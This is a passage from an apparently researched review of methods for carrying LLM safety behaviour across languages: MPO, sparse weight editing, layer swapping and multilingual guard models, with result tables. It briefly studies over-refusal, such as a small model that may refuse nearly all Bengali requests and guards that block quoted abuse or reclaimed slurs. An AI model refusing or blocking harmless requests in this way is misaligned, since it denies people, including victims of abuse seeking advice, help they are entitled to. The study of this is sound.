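Before training, the average reward gap of Llama 3.1 8B was 1.58 in English and 0.04 in Bengali. Since e^1.58 is about 4.9, a typical token in the safe English answer was nearly five times as likely as one in the unsafe answer. In Bengali, the two were almost equally likely. The model gave unsafe answers to 9% of the requests in English and 55% in Bengali.

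Training then minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over the examples:

loss = (β·RG_target − RG_English)² + ‖h − h_ref‖²

- **RG_target** is the reward gap for the request in the language that needs improvement, and it changes during training.
- **RG_English** is the gap for the English version of the same request in a frozen copy of the original model, so it stays fixed.
- **β** scales the target language's gap.
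- **h and h_ref** are the internal vectors of the model in training and of the frozen copy at the last token of the English text. Keeping them close together protects the model's English.

Suppose β is 1, the English gap is 1.5 and the Bengali gap is 0.1. The first term is then (0.1 − 1.5)² = 1.96. Training lowers it by making the safe Bengali answer more likely and the unsafe one less likely. The term stops pushing the Bengali gap up when it reaches 1.5, and pushes it back down if it goes higher. IPO also uses a fixed target, but it is the same for every pair, while in MPO each English example sets a separate target.

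The researchers trained on only 100 English pairs and their translations into six languages. The table shows unsafe-response rates on MultiJail for Llama 3.1 8B, including versions trained with DPO and KTO on the same data.

| Training | English | Chinese | Korean | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 14.6% | 20.3% | 52.4% | 16.8% | 49.5% | 37.8% |
| DPO | 6.4% | 3.2% | 15.9% | 2.5% | 22.9% | 37.1% |
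| KTO | 4.8% | 6.7% | 21.6% | 4.8% | 30.8% | 42.9% |
| MPO | 2.2% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 1.9% | 12.4% | 10.8% |

DPO hardly changed the rate of unsafe answers in Swahili, while MPO cut it by 71%. However, MPO cut the English rate by 85%. Bengali speakers were 3.4 times as likely as English speakers to get an unsafe answer before training and 5.6 times as likely afterwards, although both risks were much lower by then. The gains were smaller in Gemma 2 9B, where the Bengali rate fell only from 20.3% to 16.5%.

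Training did little harm to general ability. In the target languages, Llama's average score rose from 40% to 45% on maths problems and fell by less than one point on general knowledge. The second term of the loss helped preserve that ability. Without it, the average unsafe-response rate was slightly lower (4.9% against 6.0%), but the model did worse in conversation.

These tests can't show whether the model refuses more harmless requests. The safety test also counts only meaningful refusals as successes, so it favors them over other safe replies. Given the Singlish results, researchers should test MPO on harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones.

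MPO also depends on how well the model behaves in English. Using the Bengali reward gap as the target instead raised the average unsafe-response rate from the original 32% to 58%. A similar problem could arise with local harms. If the model doesn't treat a translated local insult as harmful in English, the English gap will be small, and MPO will train the model to be just as lenient in the other language.

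### Editing and merging models

Some methods transfer safety by changing a model's parameters directly, without further training. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, first look for "safety neurons", which respond very differently to harmful and harmless requests. In their tests, well-resourced languages shared more of these neurons with one another than poorly resourced languages did. Simply amplifying the English safety neurons therefore helped some languages more than others.

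Their method instead calculates a change, ΔW, to the weights that feed these neurons:

minimise ‖X_harm ΔW − D‖² + γ‖X_safe ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

X_harm contains the model's internal vectors for harmful requests in the target language. D is the difference between how strongly the neurons should respond, based on English, and how strongly they respond now. The first term reduces this difference, the second discourages changes in how the neurons respond to harmless requests, whose vectors are in X_safe, and the third keeps the edit small. The constants γ and λ set the balance between the terms. This is a form of linear regression, so it can be solved in one pass. The researchers then keep only the strongest directions of change, to avoid fitting noise in a small sample.

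They tested the method on 313 harmful requests, machine-translated from English, and compared it with MPO. The table gives the number of unsafe responses.

| Model and language | Original | Editing | MPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, English | 16 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Bengali | 98 | 60 | 25 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Hebrew | 48 | 24 | 17 | 11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, English | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
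| Llama 3.2 3B, Bengali | 110 | 65 | 91 | 58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Hebrew | 39 | 46 | 36 | 36 |

Editing was better than MPO for Llama in Bengali but worse for Qwen, and combining the two methods usually worked best. Editing made both Llama models tested slightly less safe in Hebrew. It changed scores on maths and general knowledge by less than one point in four of the seven models, but the other three lost two points or more on at least one of these tests.

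In the most dramatic result, Qwen2 1.5B went from 187 unsafe responses in Bengali to one after MPO and editing. This result is the hardest to interpret, because a model this small may have learned to refuse almost anything in Bengali. Only a test with harmless Bengali requests could rule that out.

Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, merge two versions of one model. They fine-tune one copy on 2,000 English safety examples and another on 70,000 to 80,000 ordinary examples in the target language. For each layer, they measure what share of each copy's total change from the original model occurred in that layer. The merged model takes the layer from the copy with the clearly larger share, or uses the average of the two if neither share is clearly larger.

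The table shows unsafe-response rates on MultiJail, with Gemma 3 27B as the judge.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Language copy | Merged | Qwen3 8B | Language copy | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 37.8% | 57.9% | 12.8% | 10.7% | 44.6% | 6.4% |
| Telugu | 47.4% | 49.3% | 32.6% | 50.0% | 52.8% | 45.5% |
| Bengali | 42.8% | 50.0% | 31.2% | 32.0% | 36.8% | 26.3% |
| Swahili | 55.9% | 58.5% | 48.8% | 72.9% | 73.4% | 74.3% |

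Adapting a model to a language made it less safe in every case. Merging then made it safer than it had been before adaptation, except for Qwen in Swahili. The merged models scored close to the language-adapted copies on general tests. But Llama's English safety copy was safer on its own than the merged model in all four languages, so merging trades some safety for better language skills. The new selection rule also made little difference for Llama, with an average unsafe-response rate of 31.4%, compared with 31.5% for an older method that swaps a fixed set of layers.

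In Swahili, the measured rate of unsafe responses depended more on the choice of judge than on the choice of method. Gemma labelled 55.9% of the original Llama's responses unsafe, while the guard model Qwen3Guard labelled only 14.7% of the same responses unsafe. In the MPO tests, which used the same model and benchmark, GPT-4o labelled 37.8% unsafe. Swahili speakers would need to label a sample of responses to establish how much either method helps in Swahili.

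### Guard models in many languages

A service can add a guard model to any chat model to block unsafe requests and answers, and developers can update the guard without retraining the chat model. According to their developers, PolyGuard covers 17 languages and Qwen3Guard covers 119. Sabadin and colleagues note that the multilingual training data for such guards are mostly machine translations of English safety data.

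According to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, CultureGuard's developers used language models to generate culturally specific training examples, filtered them with a safety classifier and had native speakers check them. The resulting 386,000 examples cover nine languages, and CultureGuard also worked in some languages that weren't in its training data.

A guard may not work equally well in all the languages it supports. Sabadin and colleagues tested PolyGuard and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on the same kinds of sentences as the word list. The ranking score in the table is the chance that a guard rates a random hateful sentence as more harmful than a random harmless one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows how accurately individual native speakers labelled the sentences.

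| Language | Harmless flagged, Qwen3Guard | Harmless flagged, PolyGuard | Hate missed, Qwen3Guard | Hate missed, PolyGuard | Ranking score, Qwen3Guard | Ranking score, PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 61% | 9% | 1% | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 31% | 64% | 9% | 4% | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Chinese | 23% | 61% | 24% | 6% | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Polish | 31% | 64% | 19% | 3% | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
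| Arabic | 29% | 69% | 63% | 16% | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 57% | 77% | 40% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

PolyGuard missed much less hate than Qwen3Guard but flagged about twice as many harmless sentences. Their ranking scores, which don't depend on how strict a guard is, were similar. Both guards did little better than chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, although PolyGuard's developers had trained it on both languages. Stricter settings in these languages would make either guard block more harmless speech without making it much better at telling hate from harmless text.

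Larger guard models widened the gap between languages. In the nine languages other than Arabic and Hindi, the average ranking score rose from 0.65 for a small version of Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the 8B version. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54.

The results probably make the guards look worse than they are in normal use. The guards' developers built them to check requests to chat models, not to moderate single hateful statements, and the harmless test sentences were deliberately confusing. Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells safety software. But people ask chat models about insults they have received, and a guard that flags quoted abuse could block a victim's request for advice. The small Qwen3Guard flagged about two-thirds of sentences that quoted or mentioned hate speech to oppose it, and about half of harmless uses of reclaimed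 slurs.

### From the bare model to the product

Benchmark scores describe models without filters, and a filter can widen or narrow the gap between languages because its accuracy also varies by language. Suppose that a share r of a model's responses are harmful, and the guard catches a share d of these. The share of responses that are harmful and reach the user is then

s = r(1 − d).

A guard can widen or narrow the gap between languages, and we can't tell which from the bare model's scores alone. If 10% of responses are harmful in English and 12% in Bengali, the gap is two percentage points. A guard that catches 90% of the harmful responses in English and 40% in Bengali would cut the rates to 1% and 7.2%, widening the gap to 6.2 points. If the rates were instead 2% and 12% and the guard caught 80% in both languages, the gap would shrink from 10 points to two.

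Users also notice when the guard blocks harmless responses. If 2% of responses are harmful and the guard wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, then out of every 1,000 responses it blocks 49 harmless ones and at most 20 harmful ones.

Guards that check requests also make toxicity benchmarks harder to interpret, because a product that used Llama Guard might have blocked many of the prompts in PolygloToxicityPrompts before the model wrote anything. Testing the whole product would require sending the same requests in each language and recording what the user receives, including refusals and error messages.

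### Which remedy for which shortfall?

The remedies address different causes of the gap, so the best choice depends on what a language lacks.

| Remedy | Shortfall it addresses | What it leaves unsolved | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered pretraining text | Abuse the model could imitate | Abuse in languages the filter reads badly | Loss of dialect, reclaimed words and replies to abuse |
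| Translated preference data | Missing safety data | Local harms and colloquial language | Translation errors |
| Native preference data | Missing safety data and local harms | Languages with few available writers | Writers' pay, and over-refusal without harmless examples |
| MPO | Weak transfer from English | Harms the model doesn't recognise in English | Possible over-refusal |
| Weight editing and layer swapping | Weak transfer, with little or no extra safety data | Languages the model represents badly, such as Swahili | Lower general ability in some models |
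| Guard models | Unsafe behaviour of the chat model | Languages the guard reads badly | Blocked harmless speech |

Native data seems most useful for local harms, but collecting it for every language would be a huge task. In the review by Krasnodębska and colleagues, 85% of the multilingual safety datasets included an Indo-European language, while fewer than 11% included a Turkic, Uralic or Dravidian one. Tamil and Telugu, both Dravidian languages, have tens of millions of speakers each.

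MPO with weight editing is the only combination of different methods here with results across several languages. An obvious next step is to combine MPO with native prompts about local harms. The English reward gap may be a poor target for these prompts, so native speakers could set a minimum gap instead. Weight editing could protect legitimate speech better if the harmless examples in X_safe included dialect, reclaimed slurs and quoted abuse, since the method is designed to leave the model's response to those examples unchanged.

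Researchers also haven't tested whether the methods that improve refusals reduce toxic degeneration. The tests of MPO, weight editing and layer swapping all used harmful requests. Running the modified models on PolygloToxicityPrompts or RTP-LX would take little work because the prompts already exist.

Most of the models in these experiments had nine billion parameters or fewer. These methods may be less necessary for larger models, which represent more languages well, but the earlier results on Apertus show that size alone doesn't make a model safer outside English. A useful trial would apply the same native data, MPO and guard, separately and then together, to a small and a large model, and measure unsafe responses and over-refusal in each language.
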